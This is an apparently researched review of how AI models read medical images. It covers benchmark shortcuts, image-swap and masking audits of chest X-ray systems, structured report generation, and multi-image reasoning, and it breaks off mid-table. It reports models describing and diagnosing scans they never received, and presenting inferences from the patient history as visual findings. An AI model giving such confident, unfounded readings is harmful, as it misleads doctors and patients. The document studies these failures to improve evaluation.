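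Other models often describe images that are missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them with no image attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked repeatedly to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Someone whose upload fails could therefore get a detailed and alarming reading of an image the model never received.

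Asadi and colleagues also compared four commercial models with and without images on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. That ratio overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract chance. VQA-RAD, one of the medical sets, has yes/no questions about radiology images. On such a set, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

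GPT-5.1 also scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they sent the question as if the image were there. Test designers often look for questions that models can answer without the image by explicitly asking them to guess, so they may miss some of these questions. It is not clear why the scores differed. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of the internal activity of two open models, suggests that the models sometimes behave as though they had taken in an image and sometimes answer from patterns in the text alone.

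In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The benchmark is seriously flawed, because its questions and options clearly contain enough clues to beat an expert who looks at the films. The result is much weaker evidence about GPT or Gemini, which did not receive this training and may not use the same clues.

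### Clues in the answer options

The easiest shortcut to demonstrate is inferring the answer from the options, which aren't available in clinical practice. When Wang and colleagues gave the 13 open configurations only the options, with no question or image, the configurations answered correctly 29.7% of the time. Most of the questions have four or five options, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%.

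One clue is length, because the correct diagnosis tends to be the most specific option and therefore the longest. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rewrite the options of 306 questions so that the correct one no longer stood out, while keeping the medical content the same. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, and models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often. Removing telltale phrases about place or direction lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, and removing words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered it by 3.5. Some of the loss may come from rewritten options that were more plausible, so the clues may help models less than these figures suggest.

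Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options on the 175 NEJM questions with options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20%, which is chance. Many of these questions contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so the clue must have been the original set of options. The model may have remembered that set, or the wrong options may have hinted at the right one because the question writer chose them to resemble it. With images, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. A multiple-choice score therefore depends heavily on how tempting the wrong options are.

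Their evidence on option order is weaker. When they shuffled the options, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points without images but gained 4.6 points with images. Those are changes of ten and eight answers out of 175, and either could be due to chance.

Images can also contain clues to the answer. Wang and colleagues found 4,970 markings or overlays, such as arrows and circles, in 13,940 images. After they erased the markings from 200 images, GPT-5.4-mini and two Qwen3.5 models lost 3 to 4 points, while other models lost very little. They also found 65 images with printed text that could reveal or nearly reveal the answer.

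### Filtering out questions that text can answer

Before testing, some researchers remove questions that can be answered from the text alone. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Medical thinking with multiple images* when they built MedThinkVQA from Eurorad, the library of teaching cases that also supplied half of RadM-Bench. Each question gives a history and several images and asks for the most likely of five diagnoses. For the test set, they started with the 2,996 cases for which the submitting radiologist had listed at least five possible diagnoses.

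| Filtering step | Cases removed | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with at least five possible diagnoses | | 2,996 |
| History names or hints at the correct diagnosis | 137 | 2,859 |
| Four large text-only models all answer correctly | 1,074 | 1,785 |
| Four smaller text-only models, after extra training, all answer correctly | 180 | 1,605 |
| Correct option too long, or too many similar cases | 706 | 899 |

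The first filter removed cases whose histories contained the diagnosis, a synonym, or a phrase such as "suspected" or "rule out" followed by the diagnosis. These were fewer than one case in twenty. The second filter removed cases that all four text-only models answered correctly, which were 1,254 of the remaining 2,859, or 44%. Four models guessing independently among five options would all be right once in 625 questions, or on about five of these cases, so the histories and options contained diagnostic information even when the histories did not name the disease.

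The last step dealt mainly with the length clue. The correct option was the longest in more than half of the cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and models scored 5 to 10 points higher on those cases. The final test has 720 cases, and the published steps do not account for the other 179.

This filter keeps a case even if three of the four text-only models solve it. Wang and colleagues later trained a simple guesser on the answer options of several benchmarks, along with facts computed from the options and the name of the source. It answered 57.8% of MedThinkVQA items correctly without being given the question or the image. An ordinary model might not do as well, because the guesser was trained on this kind of question, but the result shows that many clues to the answer remained after filtering.

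*Mirage* describes a harsher filter, which removes every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. It removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option medical questions. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. But if three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions, so a large part of the removal may reflect luck. The remaining questions are also probably harder in general, not only harder to answer from text.

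A low score on a filtered question set doesn't measure image reading alone. Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired questions to produce MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000. Models given only the text scored 5.2% on it, well below guessing, probably because the filtering favoured questions whose text misleads models. With the full input, they scored only 26.6%, slightly less than the 28.5% they scored with the image and options but no question. In a separate sample of 70 errors, the largest group, 29, came from faults in the questions or data.

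### Swapping and masking chest X-rays

A swap test gives the model a real scan, so the model has no reason to refuse to answer or to invent a scan. Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret the drop as reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But GPT-5 still followed the new image about half the time, and some of the new images may have been harder to read.

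Lotfinia and colleagues published a much more thorough audit of eight open systems in June 2026. Three are general-purpose models (Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and Mistral Small 4) and two are specialised medical models (MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med). Two more, a text-only MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1, are language models that received the questions but no images. The eighth is a simple classifier that received the images but no text, built on RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on X-rays.

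The audit used 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. In 452, the finding was present and radiologists had drawn a box around it. In another 1,400, the finding was present about half the time, and the remaining 696 asked whether a sentence from a report matched the X-ray. For each question about a finding, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with another patient's, once keeping the correct answer the same and once reversing it. They also covered the boxed region with a black rectangle. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of originally correct answers that changed.

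| System | Accuracy, all questions | Same-answer swap | Opposite-answer swap | Boxed region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 40.0% (of 25 answers) |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
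| DeepSeek-R1 7B, text only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 72.2% (findings only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 6.3% |

Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma 1.5 used the images. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question it answered, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so the changes had no clear connection with the finding. The text-only MedGemma saw no X-rays but still scored higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It usually said "yes" when asked about a finding, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where "yes" was always right. That was higher than Gemma's score, while Mistral said "yes" to only 25 of those questions. The text-only MedGemma's lead over LLaVA-Med came from the questions about report sentences. Most of those sentences contained an error, so the right answer was usually "no", which LLaVA-Med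 never gave.

To summarise the swaps, the audit subtracts the percentage of answers that changed in the same-answer swap (*c*<sub>same</sub>) from the percentage that changed in the opposite-answer swap (*c*<sub>opp</sub>):

$$\text{swap premium} = c_{\text{opp}} - c_{\text{same}}$$

For yes/no questions, this premium equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured on the replacement X-rays. A system that was originally correct is right about the new X-ray if its answer stays the same in the first swap or changes in the second. The premium is therefore 0 for any system that ignores the image, whether it answers "yes" or "no". It was about 31 points for Gemma, 30 for MedGemma 1.5, 23 for Qwen and 42 for the classifier.

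Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma 1.5 kept about half of their correct answers when a replacement X-ray reversed the right answer. They may have relied on the text, or they may have used the new X-ray and misread it. The RAD-DINO classifier, which receives no text, also kept 40% of its correct answers. The swap test shows whether answers follow the image, but when they don't, it can't distinguish between these two explanations. It also can't show which part of the image mattered. The replacement X-rays were selected only by the finding in question, so a model could have responded to tubes or other diseases that often accompany it.

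The averages leave out large differences between findings. When the right answer reversed, the four systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills part of the lung. For atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. Kale and Bajwa found the same kind of fault in MedGemma, which called most X-rays positive for atelectasis whether or not it was there.

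Masking part of an image tests whether a model's answer depends on that part. Covering the boxed region changed 17% to 34% of correct answers from Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma 1.5. A black rectangle might disturb a model wherever it is, so the audit also covered an equally large area at the far corner of the image. This changed only 3% to 10% of the three models' answers, so they rely on the boxed region to some extent.

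If a model changes few of its correct answers when the boxed region is covered, that is weak evidence of a shortcut, because radiologists sometimes change few too. Two radiologists read 100 of the X-rays with the region covered, judging from the rest of the image where necessary. One changed 38% of their correct answers and the other 13%, compared with 21% to 28% for the three models on the same X-rays. Signs of disease often extend beyond the box, and the boxes did not always cover the main location of the finding. Of 120 boxes, one radiologist rated 58 as covering it, and another rated 47.

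The reader study also compared accuracy on 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without. The two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored 50% to 73%. The systems that used images were good at detecting findings but answered "yes" on 40% to 49% of the X-rays where the finding was absent. The radiologists agreed with each other on only 81% of the X-rays, which limits how well any reader could score.

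A second set of 80 X-rays had no such negative cases, so every X-ray contained the finding. Three radiologists scored 81%, 74% and 59%, the text-only MedGemma scored 84%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes".

The audit found the same division between systems that use images and systems that don't on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays. But it included no commercial models. Results on spatial tasks suggest that the strongest commercial models may use images far better than the audited systems, and a removal test like those on GPT-5 can't settle whether they do.

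### When using the history becomes a fault

Radiologists use the patient's history, so a model that does the same is following good practice. Bayes' rule shows how the history and the image should combine. For a disease *D*, history *h* and image *x*,

$$\frac{P(D \mid h, x)}{P(\neg D \mid h, x)} = \frac{P(D \mid h)}{P(\neg D \mid h)} \times \frac{P(x \mid D, h)}{P(x \mid \neg D, h)}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of disease given the history, and the second is the evidence from the image. A good reader uses both. Suppose the history gives a 40% chance of pneumothorax, and a reader detects 90% of pneumothoraces and correctly clears 90% of X-rays without one. The chance rises to 86% if the reader reports a pneumothorax and falls to 7% if the reader reports none. For a model that ignores the image, the second factor is always 1 and the chance stays at 40%.

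Such a model can mislead a doctor when it describes its answer as something it saw. The doctor who ordered the scan already knows the history. If the model says "pneumothorax" because of the history and the doctor takes this as an independent reading, the doctor's estimate of the probability rises from 40% to 86% with no new evidence. Fluent descriptions make this mistake easy to make. In *Mirage*, the explanations that models wrote without images looked no different from those they wrote with them.

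A history can also be wrong. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, 2023) tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two open models on 1,014 medical cases. Accuracy rose steadily as the text became more informative, but even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis sharply reduced accuracy on cases that the models could diagnose from the image alone. These models are now old, and the size of the effect may have changed. The danger is greatest for patients whose doctor suspects the wrong disease, and these patients most need an independent reading.

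A model that depends on the patient's history is of little use for patients who arrive without one. Mercor (2026), a company that tested six models on medical questions with images, quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol on patients brought in from the street with no baseline data.

Using the history is therefore a fault when it replaces the image, when the model presents an inference from it as a visual finding, or when a wrong history overrides what the scan shows. Comparing answers with and without the image can catch the first problem, both in testing and in use. Asadi and colleagues report a companion study of heart-imaging models in which a controlling program made this comparison, rephrased questions, and checked different types of scan against each other. The combined system stopped describing images it had not received, without losing diagnostic accuracy.

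## Free-text and structured reports written from scans

Unlike a model answering a question about a scan, a model writing a report isn't told what to look for. It has to choose which parts of the image to describe and make clear which parts look normal. Most research on report writing uses chest X-rays.

### Three meanings of "structured"

"Structured reporting" has three meanings. In the simplest, every report has the same headings in the same order, such as airways, lungs, heart and bones, and the radiologist writes ordinary sentences under each one. The radiologist can still leave a section almost empty.

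A checklist is stricter than free text because every item needs an entry. If the list includes the pleural space (between the lung and the chest wall), the report has to record something about it, even if only "no fluid".

Machine-readable fields store each entry under a fixed name so that software can find it. A hospital could then search for every patient with fluid around the right lung without interpreting sentences. Programmers often write these fields in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values.

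A report can have any of these features without the others. A doctor can complete a checklist on paper that no software can read, and a JSON file can hold a page of loose prose in a single field. Constrained decoding forces a model to produce valid fields by blocking any next word that would break the format. The values in those fields can still be wrong, and the constraint itself can cause errors. If the only permitted values for pneumothorax are "present" and "absent", the model has to pick one even when the X-ray cuts off the top of the lung, where the air often collects. Adding a third value, such as "cannot assess", avoids this problem.

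### Putting an existing report into a template

A model can fill in a template from a radiologist's written report without seeing the scan. It sorts the radiologist's statements into fields, and it can go wrong only by leaving something out, putting it in the wrong field or adding to it.

In October 2026, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues structured the whole archive of a Munich university hospital, about 2.1 million reports (*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*). They used gpt-oss-120B, an open text-only model from OpenAI, and 150 templates. The model chose the type of scan, then the examination, then the template, and then filled in the fields. It was supposed to write "not mentioned" in any field the original report didn't cover.

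Five radiology residents checked 920 of the filled templates against the originals and left 88.7% of the 24,638 fields unchanged. They flagged content unsupported by the original in 1.0% of X-ray reports (5 of 513) and 1.5% of CT reports (6 of 407).

Those rates apply only to reports for which the model chose a suitable template, because the residents corrected only those reports. In a separate random sample of 914 reports, the model chose a suitable template for 82.3% overall but for only 54.1% of those that covered several body regions. The residents also started from the model's output instead of filling in blank templates, which may have made them more lenient.

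Omissions were much more common than inventions. A radiologist reviewed the 100 reports that differed most from their corrected versions and found that the main error was incomplete copying in 63, misplaced or wrong copying in 29 and invention in 4. Puttkammer and colleagues consider omissions the easier problem because they leave a visible empty field or placeholder. But "not mentioned" looks the same whether the radiologist never discussed the bones or the model skipped the sentence about them, so someone still has to check the original.

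A radiologist had already read every scan in the archive, so these low error rates don't show how well a model writes reports from images.

### Writing the report from the image

In *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4's image-reading versions, including GPT-4o, on 800 chest X-ray studies from three public collections. They scored each report by the conditions it described as present. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o's average F1 over 14 conditions was 0.134 on the MIMIC-CXR collection, while the best published figure for a specialised system was 0.473. Adding the reason for the examination to the prompt doubled GPT-4o's score to 0.273, another sign that such models relied heavily on text.

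Most of GPT-4o's failure was in reading the images, which the researchers then tested separately from writing the reports. They grouped the X-rays by the condition actually present and asked GPT-4o to name the conditions it saw. It named much the same mix in every group, with no statistically detectable difference between them (p = 1.00). When the researchers supplied the correct conditions as text, its reports became more accurate, but were still worse than those of a small Llama 2 model they had trained for the task.

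Radiologists also disliked the early reports. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) compared reports from a specialised model, GPT-4 with vision and radiologists. Four radiologists ranked the reports. According to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*, they most often ranked the specialised model's reports first (60.0%) and GPT-4's last (73.6%).

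Eun Kyoung Hong, who led that study, and colleagues then compared four newer systems on 212 chest X-rays (*American Journal of Roentgenology*, 2026). The four were Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, and three radiology systems, Harrison.Rad 1, MAIRA-2 and MedRAX. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Hong says that, depending on the system, 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained a hallucination. Hong uses that word for anything that was not in the input, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place.

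The figures for individual systems come from Harrison.ai, which makes the best-performing system, Harrison.Rad 1, and so had a reason to choose flattering ones. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues) gives hallucination rates of 53.8% for MedRAX, 19.3% for MAIRA-2, 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 and 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1. These fit the range that Hong gives. Each radiologist preferred the Harrison.Rad 1 report in 39% to 67% of cases and the Gemini 2.5 report in 6% to 9%. Gemini was the least popular even though it made fewer unsupported statements than two of the radiology systems, so other qualities of its reports must have made radiologists dislike them.

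Seah, Harrison.ai's chief medical officer, writes in *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* that acceptance of the company's reports was "up to 75.5%". That is above the top of Hong's range and is probably the figure for the most generous reader.

General-purpose models have improved since then, at least on automatic metrics. Mall and colleagues tested Harrison.ai's next model against GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They concede that general-purpose and chest-specialised models beat it on individual metrics in a few tests of chest X-ray reporting, which is credible because it goes against the company's interest. They attribute part of this result to metrics that give more weight to wording than to clinical accuracy. On Harrison.ai's own mock version of a British radiology exam, GPT-5.4 scored 44 against a pass mark of 73.2 and the company's model scored 86.5, but the company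 has not released the questions. No published study appears to have had radiologists grade reports by the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Specialised models compared with radiologists' own reports

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, tested five specialised models, but no general-purpose ones, on 478 patients who had come to a Seoul emergency department with fever or breathing symptoms. Three chest radiologists graded the models' reports and the hospital's original reports without knowing the source of each.

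| Report writer | Median length (words) | Serious miss (RADPEER 3b) | Acceptable with at most minor edits | Content one X-ray cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

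Grade 3b is the worst on the RADPEER scale. The last column covers statements about things like an earlier scan, a side view or a measurement, but not a false report of a pneumothorax.

AIRead missed fewer findings than the hospital's radiologists, and graders rated its reports more acceptable, but there are reasons for caution. Both senior researchers on the study are affiliated with Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead. The radiologists wrote extremely short reports, as is usual in Korea, and graders may have marked down a five-word report for what it left out. During the last part of the study period, senior radiologists also covered emergency shifts on top of their normal work because trainee doctors were on strike.

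The grades for MedGemma and Lingshu show that clear writing is not a sign of an accurate reading. MedGemma's reports covered the chest exhaustively, and its rate of serious misses was close to the radiologists', but graders found its language clear in only 70% of cases. Lingshu's reports were clear in 88% of cases but had by far the most serious misses.

A model's acceptance rate means little unless the same graders also assess radiologists' reports. Lim and colleagues' graders accepted 74.3% of radiologists' reports. In a separate 2025 challenge reported by Seah, 113 radiologists graded reports blind and accepted 79.6% of those by radiologists and 65.4% of those by Harrison.Rad 1. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers a third study, in which graders accepted 89.2% of radiologists' reports and 88.4% of a specialised model's, though the model's reports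 were less acceptable than the radiologists' on a stricter standard. A model with 75% acceptance would have matched the radiologists in Lim and colleagues' study but fallen 14 points short of those in the third.

A model's score also depends on the share of normal scans in the test. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which describes MedGemma, experts judged 68% of the model's reports on normal X-rays to be at least as good as the originals, but only 49% of its reports on abnormal ones. At those rates, the overall figure would be 64% on a test with 80% normal X-rays and 53% on a test with 20%.

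Even acceptable drafts may save little time. Hong cites a trial with 22 radiologists and nearly 12,000 chest X-rays in which an AI assistant cut average reading time from about 189 seconds to 160. Hong also warns that checking and correcting a draft can take as much effort as writing the report from scratch.

### One chest X-ray in prose and as a checklist

Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) printed one chest X-ray report in both free-text and structured form in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*. They made training examples for a specialised model in two steps, neither of which used the X-ray. A text-only model expanded a radiologist's short report into a region-by-region reading, and then a text-only model condensed that reading into a structured report.

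| Item | Radiologist's prose | Structured version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | Check a right-sided chest tube | Not provided |
| Medical devices | Chest tube at the base of the right lung | Chest tube at the base of the right lung |
| Windpipe and main airways | No statement | Open |
| Lungs and pleural space | Small right pneumothorax; small right effusion (fluid) with a shadow that could be atelectasis; left side clear | The same findings, without the suggestion of atelectasis |
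| Centre of the chest and lung roots | No statement | Normal; no enlarged lymph nodes |
| Heart | Enlarged | Enlarged |
| Upper abdomen and diaphragm | No statement | No free air; diaphragm normal |
| Bones and soft tissues | No statement | Normal |

In a checklist, a doctor who wants to know about the ribs finds an entry in a fixed place. If a free-text report doesn't mention the ribs, the radiologist may have found nothing worth mentioning or may have forgotten to look. A checklist can show that the ribs weren't checked, provided the writer can leave an item blank or mark it as not assessed.

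This structured report instead fills four of its seven anatomical entries with normal findings that have no basis in the radiologist's report. These findings may well be true, since most people's ribs are intact and a radiologist would probably have mentioned a fracture. But a doctor reading "Bones: normal" will assume that someone checked the bones. The text model was instructed to comment on absent abnormalities as well as present ones, and "normal" is the most likely way to complete such an entry. With Puttkammer and colleagues' placeholder, those four entries would have read "not mentioned".

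Myronenko and colleagues used a text model to rewrite about 100,000 reports in the longer region-by-region style, then trained their model on them. They acknowledge that the added length can introduce mild speculation. Many of the rewritten reports describe a region as normal because the text model had no information about it, so a model trained on them may learn to write "normal" as part of the format.

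Models that do receive the image run the same risk, because a completed item does not show that the model could have detected the problem. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports an August 2026 study that advised against using the tested vision-language models to find nodules. If 10% of patients have a nodule, and a model detects 40% of nodules and correctly reports none on 90% of the other X-rays, an entry of "no nodules" would lower the chance of a nodule only from 10% to about 7%.

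### Whether a template changes what a model reports

Few published studies have tested whether a template helps or harms by giving a general-purpose model the same scans twice, asking once for free prose and once for a completed template. The closest is Jiang and colleagues' 2024 work, in which GPT-4o either wrote a report directly or first labelled a fixed list of conditions and then wrote the report from its labels. Both methods produced prose reports, so the comparison tests a checklist as an intermediate step, not as a report format.

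| Collection | F1 on five common conditions: prose / list first | RadGraph F1: prose / list first | Unsupported content: prose / list first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.153 / 0.272 | 0.163 / 0.119 | 0.587 / 0.397 |
| IU X-ray | 0.045 / 0.161 | 0.203 / 0.144 | 0.303 / 0.197 |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.191 / 0.339 | 0.112 / 0.077 | 0.680 / 0.400 |

RadGraph F1 measures how much the medical terms in a report, and the relations between them, overlap with those in a radiologist's report. Filling in the list before writing the report raised the score for the five conditions and reduced unsupported content, but it also made the reports less like the radiologists'.

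The gain on the five conditions is weaker evidence for checklists than it looks. Another prompt gave GPT-4o the instructions about the conditions without the separate labelling step and produced 65% to 91% of the same gain, so most of the gain came from naming the conditions. A model can also raise its F1 by answering "present" more often, and the same study found that GPT-4o's labels hardly depended on the X-ray. The list may only have prompted GPT-4o to mention common diseases more often.

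Lingshu's results suggest that direct questions can bring out findings that a free-text report leaves out. When Kale and Bajwa asked it directly about pneumothorax, it detected 86% of cases, but its reports on Lim and colleagues' emergency patients mentioned none of nine. With an 86% chance of detecting each case, it would miss all nine less than one time in a million. However, the two studies used different X-rays, and Lim and colleagues confirmed their cases with CT, which reveals pneumothoraces too small to see on an X-ray. Direct questions can also cause false alarms, as they did with Lingshu.

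Templates could also make reports worse. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, models that wrote out their reasoning did worse on medical image questions, and labelling a list before writing is a similar extra step. Whether templates improve reports by current general-purpose models is an open question, and the answer could easily differ between models.

### How the choice of reference report changes the score

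A fair test of templates would also need fair scoring. Automatic metrics compare each report with a radiologist's reference report, but radiologists describe the same image in very different ways. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, measured how much this affects scores. They used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite reference reports in 12 styles without changing the medical content. One version put the findings under headings, another turned them into continuous prose, and others listed every normal finding or kept only the important abnormalities. The reports they scored came from nine open models, all specialised rather than general-purpose, and covered four chest X-ray collections.

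Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reference reports and found that only 1.2% of pairs differed in a way that could change a patient's treatment. Changes in a model's score therefore came almost entirely from style.

Rewording the reference report changed some scores drastically. One model's report missed a granuloma, a small and usually harmless nodule, but was correct that the pleura was otherwise normal. GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to match the findings in two reports, scored it 0.833 against the original reference. The rewritten reference described the normal pleural findings more generally. GREEN did not match that description to the model's wording, and the score fell to 0.

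Rewriting the reference reports also changed which model scored best. On MIMIC-CXR, the model Libra scored significantly better than CheXOne on the RadCliQ metric when compared against the original references. Across the 12 rewritten sets, Libra was significantly better in two, tied in four and significantly worse in six. In another collection, merging separate statements about the heart and the centre of the chest into one phrase improved MedVersa's score and worsened MedGemma's. MedVersa already used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports, compared with 0.7% for MedGemma.

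Just putting the reference report under headings could shift a model's average RadCliQ score by more than the typical spread of scores between the models and collections. Scoring a template report and a prose report against the same prose reference would therefore partly measure which one looked more like the reference. Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring each model against several equivalent references and reporting how much the results vary. A hospital that wants reports in its own style should choose references in that style.

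CRIMSON, the metric least affected by style, does not score normal findings by design. A model that fills every empty item with "normal" therefore loses no points on CRIMSON, and it can score higher on metrics that count normal findings because many of its guesses will match the reference. Neither kind of metric can detect a correct entry that the model never checked against the image.

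## Reading several images of one patient together

Most tests of report writing give a model one chest X-ray at a time. A radiologist usually has more to work with, such as front and side views, hundreds of CT slices, both an MRI and a CT, or last year's scan and today's. Some findings, like the growth of a nodule, can only be seen by comparing images.

### Four kinds of comparison

| What the reader compares | Clinical example | What has to match |
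|---|---|---|
| Several views or slices of one study | A side view shows whether a round shadow on the frontal chest X-ray lies inside the lung | The same spot in every view; the order and spacing of slices |
| Different scan types of one patient | PET shows a spot that takes up a lot of sugar, and CT shows which lymph node it is in | Position in the body; dates close enough that the disease has not changed |
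| The same patient at different times | A lung nodule measured 6 mm last year and measures 9 mm now | The same nodule, scanned and measured in the same way; the order of the dates |
| A patient and a reference image | A normal elbow X-ray from a child of the same age helps to tell a growing piece of bone from a fracture | Body part, view and age; a reference that really is normal |

A bad match causes a different error in each case. A reader who doesn't recognise one lesion in two views may count it twice. If a patient takes a shallower breath for the second of two chest X-rays, the lungs look whiter and the heart wider, so the patient can appear to be getting worse when nothing has changed. Most differences between a patient's scan and a reference image from another person have nothing to do with disease.

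The reader also has to know which feature to compare. Two chest CTs can look alike overall but differ in the lymph nodes or the width of the pulmonary artery, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology*.

The strongest current models can do some of the matching. In the October 2026 alignment test, GPT-6 Astra could usually tell whether two MRI scans lined up. GPT-4o had trouble with simpler tasks. In *Medical Large Vision Language Models with Multi-Image Visual Ability* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2025), it correctly answered 42.3% of 1,403 questions that depend on keeping track of which image is which, such as which of two mammograms shows the breast from above. When shown both standard views of a breast and asked for the BI-RADS category, a grade of how suspicious the breast looks, it was right on 17.0% of 454 questions.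 None of the eight models in the study reached 30% on this task, even though Yang and colleagues had trained two of them on questions from the same collection.

### Questions that need two to five images

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *MedFrameQA*, from medical teaching videos on YouTube. They extracted still frames and transcribed the narration. GPT-4o then grouped neighbouring frames on the same topic and used the narration to write a multiple-choice question for each group. The test has 2,851 questions, each with two to five images (3.24 on average).

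All 11 models did poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 54.8%, followed by o3 at 50.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 49.7%. GPT-4o scored 45.67%, and MedGemma 27B, a specialised model, scored almost the same. These 2025 results serve as a baseline.

Yu and colleagues describe two errors by OpenAI's o1. In a neck ultrasound, o1 recognised a pattern of blood vessels typical of a parathyroid adenoma, a benign tumour of a small gland behind the thyroid, but it ignored two other frames that showed where the growth lay and chose the wrong answer. In a spine case, a slipped disc had pushed a nerve root outwards, but o1 misread one frame and described the nerve as pushed inwards. It kept to that description, and its final answer contradicted both frames. Because a model builds on its own earlier words, one misreading can affect the rest of its reasoning. The two cases were hand-picked, so they can't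 show how common either error is.

Yu and colleagues contrast GPT-4o's 45.67% with its 69.91% on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about single images. The two scores are not directly comparable. VQA-RAD has different questions, including yes/no questions that are easier to guess, and the 69.91% comes from another research group's study. GPT-4o was also one of three models that Yu and colleagues used to filter their draft questions. They dropped 803 questions on which all three models were right or all three gave the same wrong answer, and so removed many that GPT-4o could answer. Even if it had answered all 803 correctly, putting them back would raise its score only to 58%, so the filter explains only part of the gap.

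A fairer comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who turned VQA-RAD questions into multi-image ones by grouping similar images and adding wording such as "in the first image". GPT-4o scored 69.0% on 300 of these, almost the same as its reported score on the single-image version. The samples differ and the margin of error is about 5 points, but extra images alone don't seem to have hurt GPT-4o much. Each question still depended on only one image, so the questions didn't test whether GPT-4o could combine evidence from several.

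The number of frames made little difference within MedFrameQA either. GPT-4o scored 47.3% with two frames and 45.4% with five, while MedGemma rose from 43.7% to 48.1%. GPT-4o dropped to 40.2% on four-frame questions, but there were only 256 of them, so the margin of error is 6 points.

Yu and colleagues also conclude that models that reason at length did better, though the evidence is mixed. QvQ-72B, a reasoning model, scored 3.8 points higher than its non-reasoning counterpart Qwen2.5-VL-72B but slightly lower than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which doesn't reason at length.

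### Whether more images help or hurt

In *Beyond Single View*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) presented a broader test, MedMultiBench, at the ACL conference on computational linguistics. Its 11,392 samples fall into four groups: joint reasoning (combining several images), comparative analysis (telling images apart), comprehensive perception (order, counting and change over time) and in-context learning (answering after seeing worked examples). The researchers tested 13 models, six open and seven closed. The table gives one task from each group.

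| Group | Task | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
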